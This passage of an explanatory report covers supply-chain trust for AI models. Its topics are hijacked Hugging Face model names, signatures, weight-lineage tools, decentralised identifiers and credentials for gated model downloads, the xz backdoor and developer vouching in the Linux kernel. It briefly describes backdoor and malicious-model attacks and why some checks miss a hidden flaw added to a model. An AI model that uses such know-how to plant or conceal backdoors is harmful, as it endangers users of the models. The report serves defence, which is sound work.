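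Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 tested this on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. They registered abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still listed, and uploaded models containing code that connected back to their machine. On both services, deploying the model gave them control of the environment it ran in. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared. In September, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the underlying risk remained.

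The easiest defence is to request an exact version. Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents, so an attacker who takes over the repository's name can't reproduce the old identifier with different files, and the download fails. The user also stops receiving updates until somebody reviews a new version and changes the identifier. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage.

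A signature check also stops the attack, because the new owner of the name can't sign as the old one. This doesn't hold if the old owner was an organisation that signed with Sigstore through email addresses on a domain that has since lapsed.

Organisations can prevent the problem by leaving their old accounts open. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Claiming inactive username* says the company neither removes inactive accounts nor gives their names to others. Gu and colleagues recommended that hubs limit the reuse of well-known names, which would protect everyone else. This would make some good names unavailable, but that seems a minor drawback.

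### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A publisher can sign a model that he has deliberately sabotaged, and an intruder who controls the publisher's workflow can use it to sign one. The signature is valid in both cases, and it still helps investigators afterwards by tying the files to an account or a workflow. Brandes similarly says that signatures give organisations that bring in outside files better evidence but don't determine whether a file should be let in.

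A signature on finished weights also doesn't show how the publisher trained them. The publisher may have unknowingly used poisoned data, or copied another company's model and described it as their own. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a neutral platform do the training. The developer submits a dataset, a model and settings. The platform then runs the job, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting record, so users no longer have to rely on the developer's account of the training.

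The platform can guarantee its records only because developers can't run their own code on it. The prototype supports a few simple tasks in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and falls far short of what a company needs to train a large language model. Users also have to trust the platform's operator. The record shows which dataset the developer used, but not whether it was clean.

### Comparing the weights of unsigned models

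Most models are unsigned, but their weights contain evidence of where they came from. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, that estimates whether two models share an origin.

The kit first compares the models' configurations. If these don't settle the matter, it examines the weights in five ways, one of which is to calculate the cosine similarity of corresponding layers. For two layers with weights a and b, this is

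cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The result is close to 1 if one model is a lightly modified copy of the other, and close to 0 if different developers trained them separately, even when the designs are identical. The kit combines the five measures into one score and treats two models as related if the score reaches 0.70.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and the kit classified 107 of the 111 correctly. The published error rates imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed copy. Cisco attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers.

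One false match in 56 is a good result for a single comparison, but the kit can also search a database of about 150 known models. At that rate, an unrelated model would wrongly match between two and three of them on average. The true rate is probably lower because Cisco chose difficult pairs for its test, but a match from a search still needs a closer look before anyone accuses a developer of copying.

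Weight comparison is most useful for checking publishers' claims about which model theirs was derived from, for example when a licence restricts copies. It is of little use against tampering, because an attacker who adds a hidden flaw to a Llama model changes the weights only slightly, and the kit will correctly report that the result is related to Llama.

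## Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

A university can issue a researcher a verifiable credential, which is a statement about her that the university signs in much the same way as a publisher signs a model. She can then use it to prove to a model repository that she is qualified without sending her passport, and sometimes without giving her name.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, distinguishes three roles in its *Threat Model for Decentralized Credentials* (2026). The issuer (here the university) makes the statement and signs it. The holder (the researcher) keeps it, usually in a wallet app on her phone, and decides when to show it. The verifier (the repository) checks it before relying on it.

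The repository needs the university's public key to check the signature. A decentralised identifier (DID) lets the repository look up the key without going through a central identity provider.

### What a DID document contains

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a short string such as did:web:university.example. Here, "did" marks the string as a DID, "web" names the method (the rules for looking up and changing the DID), and "university.example" identifies the university under that method. Software that looks up the DID receives a DID document. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the format of this document.

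| Entry in the document | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Identifier | States which DID the document describes |
| Authentication keys | Let others check that someone logging in controls the DID |
| Keys for signing claims | Let others check credentials issued under the DID |
| Services | Give ways to contact or deal with the DID's owner |

The document contains only public keys. Whoever can change it is the DID's controller. A controller can let someone else use a key without letting them change the document. A company could let a build job use a key this way, so that an intruder in the job could sign things but couldn't lock the company out of its identifier.

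If the university suspects that someone has copied its signing key, it creates a new key pair and replaces the public key in the document. The DID stays the same, so repositories that accept credentials from it don't have to change their settings. Credentials signed with the old key stop working, so the university has to reissue them. If it is replacing the key as a routine precaution, it can leave the old public key in the document until those credentials expire.

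A stable identifier is weak evidence that the same party still controls it. Sporny and colleagues point out that a controller can transfer a DID by handing over its private keys, and that cryptography can't reveal whether a thief also has a copy of them. They give the example of a sole trader who later forms a company and keeps using the old DID. The tax authority doesn't consider the company the same business, although the owner does.

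### Methods with and without a blockchain

Many DID methods store their documents on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, but others store them on an ordinary website or don't store them at all.

| Method | Where the document comes from | Blockchain | Can the keys change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| did:key | Software calculates it from the DID, which contains the public key | No | No |
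| did:web | A file on the owner's website | No | Yes |
| did:webvh | A file on the owner's website, with a signed history | No | Yes |
| did:ethr | Records on the Ethereum blockchain | Yes | Yes |

With did:web, anyone who takes over the domain takes over the identifier, a risk similar to the lapsed email domains described earlier. The did:webvh method reduces this risk. Its identifiers contain a hash of the first entry in their history, and each later entry contains a signature from an authorised key and a hash linking it to the previous entry. The new owner of a lapsed domain can take the history offline but can't add a valid entry to it. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF celebrates v1.0 release of did:webvh, with 3 complete implementations*, older software can read these identifiers as did:web identifiers. This makes it easier to switch from did:web, but users of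 the older software don't get the extra protection.

Developers can choose from hundreds of decentralised identifier (DID) methods. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF, ToIP Joint Announcement* names the first two to pass the foundation's review, did:webvh and did:webplus, both web-based. Two blockchain methods, did:ethr and did:cid, were still under review. The foundation looks for evidence that a method works in real systems, and says its recommendation is not a certification.

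Caballero and Curran report in *Significant Donations from DID:Webvh Community* that developers with early access to Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, found 40 vulnerabilities across the foundation's versions of the did:webvh software. The developers have fixed all of them. The errors were in the software, not in the rules of the did:webvh method, but the developers also reworded the rules to make them clearer.

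A web-based method is probably enough for a university, because people already recognise it by its domain. A blockchain is more useful to someone who has no domain or expects to lose theirs.

### A researcher asks for a gated model

Suppose a repository gives the weights of a biological model only to biosecurity researchers. The following example uses a DID for a university and OpenID for Verifiable Presentations, a protocol for requesting and showing credentials.

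1. The university confirms from its staff records that the researcher works on biosecurity. Her wallet creates a key pair and sends the university the public key.
2. The university signs a credential with her name, her department, the description "biosecurity researcher", an expiry date and her public key. The credential also contains the number 51,207, its position on a revocation list.
3. Months later, she logs in to the repository and asks for the model. The repository sends her wallet a request that states which claim it needs, together with the repository's address and a fresh random challenge.
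4. The wallet shows her who is asking and what they want to know. She approves with her fingerprint.
5. The wallet sends the claim and the university's signature. It also signs the challenge and the repository's address with her private key.
6. The repository looks up the university's DID, takes the public key from the document and checks the university's signature. It checks the wallet's signature with the public key in the credential.
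7. It downloads the university's revocation list and reads entry 51,207.
8. It confirms that it accepts this university as an issuer, and approves her account for the model. She then downloads the weights with an access token, as any approved user would.

The whole check is

accept = valid university signature ∧ valid wallet signature ∧ right challenge and address ∧ not expired ∧ not revoked ∧ accepted issuer.

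The challenge and address prevent anyone from reusing the wallet's response, as in a passkey login.

The revocation list is a row of bits, one per credential. A 0 means the credential is still valid, and the university revokes the credential by changing its bit to 1. W3C's standard for such lists requires at least 131,072 entries, which take up only 16 kilobytes, so the repository can easily download the whole list.

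With ordinary access gates, a researcher approved because of her university job keeps her access after she leaves. Revocation could fix this. If the repository stored the number of her credential's entry in the revocation list, it could check that entry again each month and block her from later versions once the university revoked the credential.

The last part of the check is deciding whether to accept the issuer, which a valid signature doesn't settle. Suzuki and Abe (2026), in *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems*, treat acceptance as a separate step. A fake university can create a DID and sign the same claim, so the repository needs a list of universities it accepts and someone to maintain it. The repository also has to know how each university defines "biosecurity researcher", since one might include students and another only senior staff.

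### What each party learns

| Party | With the credential | With a passport scan |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | The university says that this account belongs to a biosecurity researcher | Her name, date of birth, nationality, passport number and face, but not her profession |
| University | That she holds a credential, but not where she uses it | Nothing |
| Outside identity company | Not involved | Everything on the passport, usually with a selfie |
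| Thief who copies the repository's records | Which accounts belong to researchers, and at which universities | Passport pictures that he may be able to use elsewhere |

Unlike the passport, the credential gives the repository the information it needs. It also leaves much less personal data to steal. But the left-hand column applies only if the wallet reveals nothing except her profession, the repository doesn't ask the university about her individually, and the wallet's maker doesn't record what she does with it.

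The repository still knows her account's username and email address. If these contain her name, hiding the name in the credential achieves nothing.

### Selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs

Selective disclosure lets the holder show some of a credential's claims and hide the rest. Thomas Lohninger, who directs the digital rights group epicenter.works, says in Antena 3's *Actele tale, într-o singură aplicație* that someone asked for a student card could show the university's name and perhaps the subject, but not the student number.

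Hiding a claim is harder than deleting it, because the university's signature covers the whole credential and would no longer be valid. A common solution replaces each claim with a hash before signing:

hᵢ = H(saltᵢ ‖ nameᵢ ‖ valueᵢ).

The salt is a random number that differs for each claim. The university signs the list of hashes and gives the researcher the claims and salts. When she wants to reveal her profession, her wallet sends that claim with its salt. The repository hashes the two together and looks for the result in the signed list. It also sees the hashes of her other claims but can't recover the claims from them. If the claims were hashed without salts, it could find her date of birth by trying every possibility, because a century contains only about 36,500 dates and a computer could hash them all almost instantly.

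A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing the verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The canonical example, according to *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026), is proving that someone is over 18 without revealing their date of birth. Similarly, the researcher's wallet could prove that her credential has not expired without revealing the expiry date. W3C's threat model recommends using such a proof where it is sufficient, disclosing selected claims where it is not, and sharing the full credential only as a last resort.

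The two techniques differ most in unlinkability, meaning that nobody can tell whether two uses of a credential came from the same person. With salted hashes, the wallet shows the same signature and list of hashes every time. If the researcher uses the credential at a model repository and at a gene synthesis company, they can match their records even though neither has her name. A study for Germany's national consumer federation raised this problem about the country's planned wallet, according to Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*.

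The university can reduce the risk by issuing, say, 50 copies with different salts, signatures and holder keys, so that the wallet can use each copy once. The two sites then have nothing to match, but either could still identify her with the university's help if the university kept a record of the copies. Some signature schemes prevent this too, because the wallet uses the university's signature to make a fresh zero-knowledge proof for every request and never shows the site the signature itself. Sporny and colleagues include an example of such a proof, in which the holder reveals only her country of birth and uses a different DID for each site.

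### How a holder can still be identified

Even a perfect proof doesn't keep the holder anonymous if other data sent with it identifies her. If she gives the repository the same DID that she published on her university page, anyone can connect the two. Using a separate DID for each site prevents this, provided that the wallet also changes every other value unique to her, such as her public key and her position on the revocation list.

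A revocation check can also reveal her activity to the university. If the repository checks credential 51,207 individually, the university learns that she has just applied for the model. Downloading the full revocation list hides which credential is being checked, and saving the list for a day also hides when she applied. However, if the list covers only three people's credentials, even a full download narrows the applicant down to those three. Short-lived credentials don't need a revocation list, but the wallet has to contact the university more often for new ones, which W3C's threat model also counts as a tracking risk.

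People with rare attributes are the hardest to keep anonymous, because the attribute itself helps identify them. Suppose the accepted universities have issued 3,000 biosecurity credentials, six of them at one researcher's university. The repository's operators need to know which university issued her credential to check its signature, so they know she is one of six people, and the university's website may list them all. If she also reveals that she joined in 2024, she may be the only match.

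More advanced proofs can show that one of the accepted universities signed the credential without showing which. She would then be one of 3,000 possible holders. Universities can also protect privacy by keeping the claims in their credentials broad, and repositories can do so by requesting only the claims they need. Researchers in small fields should still assume that a determined repository operator can identify them.

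### Giving a model its own DID

A DID can identify a thing as well as a person, so a developer could create one for a model and put a hash of its weights in the DID document. A user who downloads the model would hash the files and compare the result with the listed hash. A match proves that whoever controls the DID listed exactly these weights, but not who the controller is, how they trained the model or whether the model is safe.

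A hash of a model's weights also tells users little about a hosted model. Otsuka and colleagues observe that two deployments of the same weights have the same identity at the model level, even if their instructions make them behave differently. A company could also publish the hash of one set of weights and run another on its server, and a user who sees only the answers could not tell.

The hash changes with every update, even a slight retraining. If the developer replaces the old hash in the document, every unaltered copy of the old version fails the check and appears to have been tampered with; otherwise, the new version fails. Compressed copies of the model, which many people download instead of the original, never match the hash.

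| Design | What happens on an update |
|---|---|
| The document contains one hash | Old copies fail as soon as the hash changes |
| The document lists the hash of every version | Old and new copies pass, but withdrawn versions need a warning |
| The hash is part of the DID | The new version has a new DID, and users have to find it |
| The publisher has a DID and signs each version separately | The DID and its document stay as they are |

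The last design is the most practical because it needs only one stable identifier, for the publisher. Each version gets a signed manifest like those in the OpenSSF format. A publisher that changes its signing key can update the key in its DID document without modifying its models. Giving each model its own DID as well seems to add little, unless the model moves to a new publisher and users need to track it.

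### How far the standards have come

W3C made the first version of DIDs an official standard in July 2022 (W3C, 2022). Most of what a repository would need is now finished, though some parts are still in testing.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DIDs 1.0 | Identifiers and their documents | Standard since July 2022 |
| Verifiable Credentials 2.0 | Contents of a credential | Standard since May 2025 |
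| OpenID for Verifiable Presentations 1.0 | Request and response | Final since July 2025 |
| DIDs 1.1 | Revised identifiers | Candidate published in March 2026 |
| DID Resolution 1 | How software looks up a DID | Candidate published in August 2026 |

W3C won't complete DIDs 1.1 until the lookup standard, DID Resolution v1, has met its own test requirements. Developers have to produce two independent working versions of every feature in that standard, according to PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026).

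W3C's threat model first appeared on January 20, 2026, and was revised in June. It is a working draft from W3C's security group that W3C as a whole has not endorsed. It warns about tracking, and also that many more sites may start to demand credentials once browsers make them easy to request. A repository that asks for an email address today could then ask for proof of employment simply because doing so is easy.

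Common standards don't guarantee that a repository can read a particular university's credential. Suzuki and Abe describe at least four families of technology for education credentials, split into more than six groups that don't work together. An industry profile specifies the technical options so that wallets and verifiers can communicate, but it doesn't cover how a verifier should decide which issuers to trust.

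### The European identity wallet

The European Union is making the largest attempt to bring such credentials into general use. Each member state must offer its people a free wallet by December 24, 2026, and some private services must accept it a year later, according to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026). The wallets can hold professional certificates as well as identity cards, so a university could in principle issue the researcher's credential to one. Using a wallet is voluntary, and member states must not disadvantage people who decline.

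Most countries will miss the deadline. In October, a product manager at the company Mobile ID told a conference that only Italy, Greece and Denmark considered themselves able to launch, as El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reports. Six more had trial versions, 17 said they were working on it, and Bulgaria admitted it would be late. The last two figures seem optimistic, since a month earlier Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* had reported that Sweden planned a release in 2028 at the earliest. It also listed Italy, France and Finland as the leaders, with Greece still in private testing, so these counts seem to depend on what each country means by ready.

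Getting the wallets to work together has been difficult. At a test event in late 2025, 74% of tests between different participants' products succeeded, but only 44% of tests against the EU's reference version did, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI*. El Español blames part of the delay on repeated changes to the technical framework, which has reached version 3.0.

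A service must register before it can request data from a wallet, which should discourage sites from asking for too much. In October, the Commission's list of registered services was still empty. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* adds that no national wallet was listed as certified in November, and that full certification may take until late 2027. A company must be registered in a member state to sign up, so a model hub with no European company couldn't use the wallets, even for its European users.

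Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on January 2, 2027, with about 40 partners. Biometric Update's *Digital identity wallet deadlines collide with expanding use cases* says the wallet will include credentials for construction workers, which serve a similar purpose to credentials for researchers. The first version won't support logins under a pseudonym, the feature that would matter most to a researcher who wants to test a model without giving her name.

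### Deployments, prototypes and model hubs

Some systems are already in use. Four banks in Moldova, which is not an EU member, accept credentials from the national wallet, and developers are using did:webvh in work to verify Linux kernel contributors. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which promotes the technology, also cites large deployments in East and Southeast Asia but gives no numbers. Breckenridge and colleagues, who are academic researchers, say decentralised credential systems have seen limited deployment.

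No model hub appears to accept verifiable credentials for gated downloads. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) finds that mainstream AI has not yet adopted decentralised governance or infrastructure, though these categories are broader than credentials.

A publisher could accept these credentials without waiting for the hub if it checked them on its own website and then approved the researcher's hub account, but this is a lot of work for a single model. A hub could build the check once for all its publishers, but it has little reason to do so until more universities issue suitable credentials. Universities, in turn, have little reason to issue them until somebody accepts them. El Español quotes a complaint about the same circular problem with the European wallet.

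### Central issuers

Critics object that authority remains centralised even when identifiers are decentralised. A university still decides who counts as a researcher, and can revoke a credential by mistake or out of spite. W3C's threat model describes a more serious risk with government credentials, where an official could cancel someone's proof of status to stop them from travelling or using services. If only a few issuers and wallet makers are accepted, they could end up deciding who may take part.

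A verifier can accept many issuers, and the holder doesn't need anyone's permission each time she uses a credential, but neither of these helps an independent researcher whom no accepted institution will vouch for.

Breckenridge and colleagues offer a possible way to create credentials without the cooperation of an issuer such as a bank or hospital. In their prototype, a program running in a protected part of a server's hardware logs in to the user's existing accounts. A language model reads the documents there, and the program signs a claim about them. An independent researcher might use this to prove her experience from her code or email, but verifiers have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the model's judgement. When the team tested a credential for product expertise, a user could noticeably raise the score by spending a modest amount on well-chosen purchases.

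Central issuers are mostly an advantage for a gated biological model, for the same reasons that institutional sign-off is. As with sign-off, people without an institution need another route.

### Lost wallets

A wallet puts many credentials on one phone. Lohninger worries that the phone becomes a single point of failure, and people without a suitable phone can't take part.

Losing a credential is usually less serious than losing control of a DID. The university can revoke the old credential and issue another to the researcher's new phone. If she also has a DID of her own and its only key was on the old phone, nobody can restore her control of the DID, and she has to start again with a new one. She can avoid this by choosing a DID method that allows several keys and storing one elsewhere.

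Thieves can also exploit recovery, as they do with ordinary accounts. A thief who convinces the university that he is the researcher and has lost his phone receives a genuine credential in the researcher's name. Universities can prevent this more easily than websites can, because they can ask the researcher to come to the office.

### Lent and sold credentials

A researcher could lend or sell her credential to someone who would not qualify for one. If the private key is in an ordinary file, she can send a copy. Wallets can prevent this by creating the key in hardware that doesn't release it. She would then have to hand over her phone and get the other person past its fingerprint lock.

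She can still help the buyer without handing over the phone. He requests the model from his own account and forwards the request to her, and she approves it. The repository receives a valid response to its challenge, and nothing in the response shows who will use the account.

A repository can at least limit each credential to one account without learning the holder's name. The wallet calculates a pseudonym,

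p = F(k, repository's address),

where k is a secret in the credential and F is a function that nobody can reverse. It then proves in zero knowledge that it used the right k. The same credential always gives the same p at this repository, so a second account stands out, but it gives an unrelated p everywhere else. Personhood credentials, which show only that someone is a real and unique person, can use the same technique. Breckenridge and colleagues cite an earlier system, zk-creds, that already offers anonymous rate limits and resistance to cloning.

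This stops a researcher from selling access to a hundred buyers, but she could still sell it to one, who could leak the model. She could also download the weights and pass them on herself. Anonymity makes both safer for her because the publisher can't find out who she is. For an ordinary research model, the privacy is worth that risk. If the model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the publisher has good reason to require a credential that includes her name, which still reveals far less than a passport scan.

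## Vouching for developers without a central register

Most open-source developers have no university or employer to certify their standing in a project. The developers they work with can best vouch for them, and projects have long relied on this trust, usually informally. In 2024, someone who had earned that trust under an invented name nearly put a backdoor, a hidden way in, on a large share of the world's servers.

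### The xz backdoor

Nearly every Linux system includes xz Utils, a set of programs for compressing files. For years, a volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained it alone. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. The following spring, accounts with little or no history complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and he began publishing releases in March 2023.

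In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of xz with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins also loads the xz library, and the altered library let anyone with a particular private key run commands without logging in. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The instruction that activated it was only in the release package, so people who read the public source repository could not see it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in late March while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer. By then it had mostly reached test editions of Linux, and there are no known victims.

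Accounts of the attack's length differ. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, from the Linux Foundation's decentralised identity group, LF Decentralized Trust, says the attacker took two years to become a maintainer. *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?*, from the identity software company Affinidi, says he spent nearly three years building his reputation. The project's public history shows that he gained permission to change the code about 14 months after his first patch, and added the backdoor about 14 months after that.

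The attacker did not have to break a login, because the account was his own.

| Check | Likely effect on Jia Tan |
|---|---|
| Passkey login | None, because he controlled the account |
| Signed releases | None, because he signed them with his own key |
| Identity document | He would have needed a forged or stolen one, or somebody willing to lend theirs |
| Meeting other developers | Somebody would have had to turn up |
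| One account per person | The complaints to Collin would have been harder to stage, if one person wrote them |
| Comparing each release with the public source | Could have exposed the extra instruction |

Many suspect a state was behind the name, though nobody has established who it was. A state can issue a genuine passport to a person who doesn't exist, so a document check would have been weak protection.

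### North Korean workers under other people's names

North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs under false identities, mainly to earn money for its government. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. Employers sent work laptops to her home, and the workers operated them from abroad to appear to be in the United States. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million.

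KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognise scams, hired one of these workers in 2024. He had passed four video interviews, and he passed a background check because he was using a real American's name. The company caught him when his new laptop began loading malware. In January 2025, the FBI warned that some North Korean workers had copied their employers' code repositories to their own accounts, and that some had used stolen data for extortion. An AI company that hired such a worker as an engineer would give him valid access to its repositories.

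*Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, a conference talk by Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026), is named after a proposed defence against the "North Korean developer" problem, which, according to its abstract, plagues open-source projects as well as companies. The best-documented cases concern paid jobs, but they still matter for open source because they show how a document check fails. If a project demanded passports from its maintainers, these developers would already know how to pass the check.

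### How the Linux kernel's developers vouch for one another

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, identify one another without a central register of legal names. Their system grew out of a 2011 break-in at kernel.org, the project's main site. Ryabitsev explains in *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* that the administrators have since assumed that an intruder could be in any of their servers at any time. They want users to trust the developers who sign the code rather than the servers that supply it.

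Users then have to know which keys belong to the developers. Kernel developers use PGP keys, the type that the GPG program creates, and sign one another's keys. If Torvalds, the kernel's head maintainer, has signed Anna's key and Anna has signed Ben's, someone who trusts Torvalds's and Anna's judgement can accept Ben's key without having met him. A network of such signatures is called a web of trust.

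Developers were strict about signing from the start. A 2011 message in the archive of LWN, a Linux news site, told them to check a key by telephone only if they knew the other person well enough to testify in court about who had been on the line. They usually sign keys at conferences, but *Getting a kernel.org account* also allows video calls:

1. The developer sends her public key to the people who will sign it.
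2. On the call, they confirm who she is from her appearance or by talking about work they have done together.
3. She reads out the key's fingerprint, and they compare it with the key they received, in case somebody swapped it on the way.
4. After the call, each of them signs the key and emails it back.
5. She sends the signed key with her application for an account.

Under the guide, signers should insist on a webcam and watch for deepfakes, but they don't have to inspect a passport. A signature means the signer has worked with the developer and vouches for her identity.

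### One signature or two

Descriptions of the kernel's entry rule often conflict because there are two rules. A kernel.org account requires signatures from at least two people who already have active accounts, with extremely rare exceptions. The applicant must also be a kernel maintainer or a high-profile developer. The public collection of developers' keys is easier to join. *Kernel developer PGP keyring* asks for one signature from somebody whose key is already in the collection. For a new key j,

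account: number of account holders who signed j ≥ 2

collection: number of keys in the collection that signed j ≥ 1.

The second rule ensures that every key has a trust path, or chain of signatures, back to Torvalds's key. The collection includes diagrams of these paths. Neither page sets a maximum length for a path. Some descriptions mention a limit of five steps, which is GPG's default for the paths it follows on a user's computer. COSCUP's *Taiwan on the Map*, the notice for a 2018 talk, lists three signatures as the requirement for an account, so the rule seems to have been relaxed since.

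A user imports Torvalds's key, marks it as trusted and downloads the collection. A script can then update the keys every night, after checking that someone the user trusts has signed the latest version of the collection. By default it refreshes the keys the user already has and doesn't add new ones.

The web of trust covers only some of the people who write the kernel. A newcomer can email a change to a maintainer without an account or a signed key, and nearly 800 people contributed for the first time to version 7.3, according to LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). The signatures mainly prevent people from posing as the maintainer, so the maintainer's review is the main protection against a bad change from a stranger.

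About nine days before Freund revealed the backdoor, Collin sent the kernel's developers a change that would have listed Jia Tan as a maintainer of their copy of the xz code. The listing would have met one condition for an account, but Jia Tan would still have needed to join at least one video call and have two account holders vouch for him.

### Weaknesses of the web of trust

People who live far from other kernel developers have trouble getting signatures. In *Putting Taiwan on the kernel.org Keysigning Map*, Tsai (2018) described how hard it was to find signers in Taiwan, which had few kernel developers. The map helps newcomers find signers by showing where account holders live and how to contact them. *The kernel.org keysigning map* includes a reminder to consider privacy before entering coordinates.

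Video calls let signers vouch for developers who live far away, but the second signature adds less protection if both signers join the same call, as the guide allows. Suppose a deepfake has a 1 in 100 chance of fooling a signer. Two signers who meet the impostor separately and judge independently will both be fooled once in 10,000 attempts. On a shared call, they see the same picture and hear the same answers, so the chance of fooling both may be much closer to 1 in 100. Separate calls would take perhaps an extra half hour of each applicant's time.

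The collection also reveals who has vouched for whom. LF Decentralized Trust points out that a web of trust works only if these relationships are public, although people may have good reasons to keep some private. An attacker can use the diagrams to find the developers whose signatures would gain him the most trust.

Ryabitsev maintains the collection by hand. A new expiry date can take several days to appear, and a developer who doesn't renew her key in time can no longer use it to sign code, or to log in to kernel.org if she has an account there. The work is manageable for one project but not for tens of thousands.

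Ryabitsev concedes that few people understand how a web of trust works. The guide recommends combining it with trust on first use, in which the software stores the first key it sees for each person and warns the user if a different one appears. This exposes an impostor only if the software has already stored the real person's key.

### Relationship, membership and personhood credentials

In October 2024, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, Jim Zemlin, cited the xz attack when he asked for a new system that would let developers prove they were real people with real working relationships, without a central identity database. The resulting proposal has three main kinds of credential.

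| Credential | Issuer | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Another developer | I know this person |
| Membership | A project | This person belongs to the project |
| Personhood | An organisation that gives each person only one | This is a real and unique person |

When two developers meet, their software creates a new DID for each of them, for use only in that relationship. Each developer then signs a relationship credential for the other. A project checks a developer's credentials and issues her a membership credential, which she can also show to other projects. OpenVTC is free software meant to let a project check and issue these credentials without building its own software.

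Relationship credentials improve on PGP signatures in some practical ways. They expire, and Affinidi says the issuer can withdraw one at any time. A developer can also replace her keys without losing her credentials, because the credentials refer to her DID. Under PGP, a developer who loses her main key has to collect her signatures again, which is why Ryabitsev recommends keeping a printed copy of the key in a bank vault.

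The proposal is vaguer about who will establish that a developer is a unique person. LF Decentralized Trust treats a personhood credential as a membership credential from a community that admits each person only once. Affinidi suggests that an employer, a government or the Linux Foundation could issue it. An employer knows who works there but can't tell whether an employee already has a credential from another issuer. A government could tell more reliably, but the system would then depend on passports again.

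About 200 people tried the technology at an event in February 2026. LF Decentralized Trust reports more than 650 connections between people, while Affinidi reports 251 connections and 148 relationship credentials. By either count, beginners can use the app. Nobody seems to have tested whether an impostor could collect credentials at such an event, though it would be a good place for that test because many attendees are strangers who are eager to connect.

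### Prague, October 2026

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading kernel maintainer, supported the proposal and was on the programme of a session about it in February. LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026) described the credentials as already "being implemented" to replace the web of trust. ASML (2026), a Harvard laboratory that took part in the same week's events, says kernel maintainers also engaged with the idea at a workshop.

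Other developers were less impressed. When Leemhuis posted the plan on kernel.org's social network, a user named krzk asked whether it was just the PGP web of trust, which is about 30 years old. Leemhuis replied that the plan was supposed to solve the old system's problems with automation and scale, but he had not looked into whether it did.

The foundation aimed to have a version ready for the Maintainers Summit, a meeting of about 30 invited kernel developers in Prague on October 8, 2026. Reed, Gore and Montgomery were due to demonstrate the system the day before at the Linux Plumbers Conference, also in Prague. They described it in their abstract as "ready to be adopted by kernel.org". Reed was also scheduled to hold a similar session, with audience participation, at Open Source Summit Europe (Reed, 2026).

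Kernel.org does not appear to have adopted it. At the end of October, the instructions for joining its key collection still described only PGP. LinuxStans reports that language models dominated the summit, where the maintainers agreed to stop asking contributors to label changes made with AI tools. Torvalds complained there about the growing number of changes from people who don't understand the kernel, and said it was time to make contributing harder for newcomers. Requiring vouching would make it harder, but a personhood credential shows only that a human is behind a change, so it would not screen out people who don't understand the kernel.

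### What the 2026 framework defines

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) defines three guarantees that the credentials must provide. It states them as ideal functionalities, a standard method in cryptography. Each one describes an imaginary, perfectly honest official who sees everything and gives out only permitted answers. A real system is secure if an attacker can learn and do no more with it than with that official.

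Sybil resistance prevents one person from posing as many. An attacker who controls m personhood credentials should be able to open at most m accounts in any one project:

accounts in the project ≤ m.

Authenticated personhood means, roughly, that nobody can pass as a person without a credential issued by a trusted authority. The holder can also prove facts that the authority has confirmed, such as her age or institution.

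For unlinkability, suppose an observer sees one account at each of two projects and has to guess whether they belong to the same person. If the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, the system should leave

Pr(correct guess) ≈ 1/2.

The construction combines personhood credentials from authorities, relationship credentials from other people and zero-knowledge proofs. The kernel's account rule shows how the parts could fit together. A developer would prove that

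she holds valid relationship credentials from members i and j, with i ≠ j,

and the project would not learn who i and j are. Personhood credentials make the condition i ≠ j meaningful, because otherwise one friend with two accounts could supply both.

The guarantees depend on the authorities that issue the credentials. If a project accepts credentials from five authorities that don't compare records, one person may be able to get a credential from each and pass the mathematical checks as five people. Comparing records would prevent this but would bring back something close to the central database that Zemlin wanted to avoid.

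The paper is a preprint. Montgomery, one of its authors, works for the Linux Foundation and was due to present the proposal in Prague, so an outside review would be useful before a large project relies on it.

### Idena and its puppeteers

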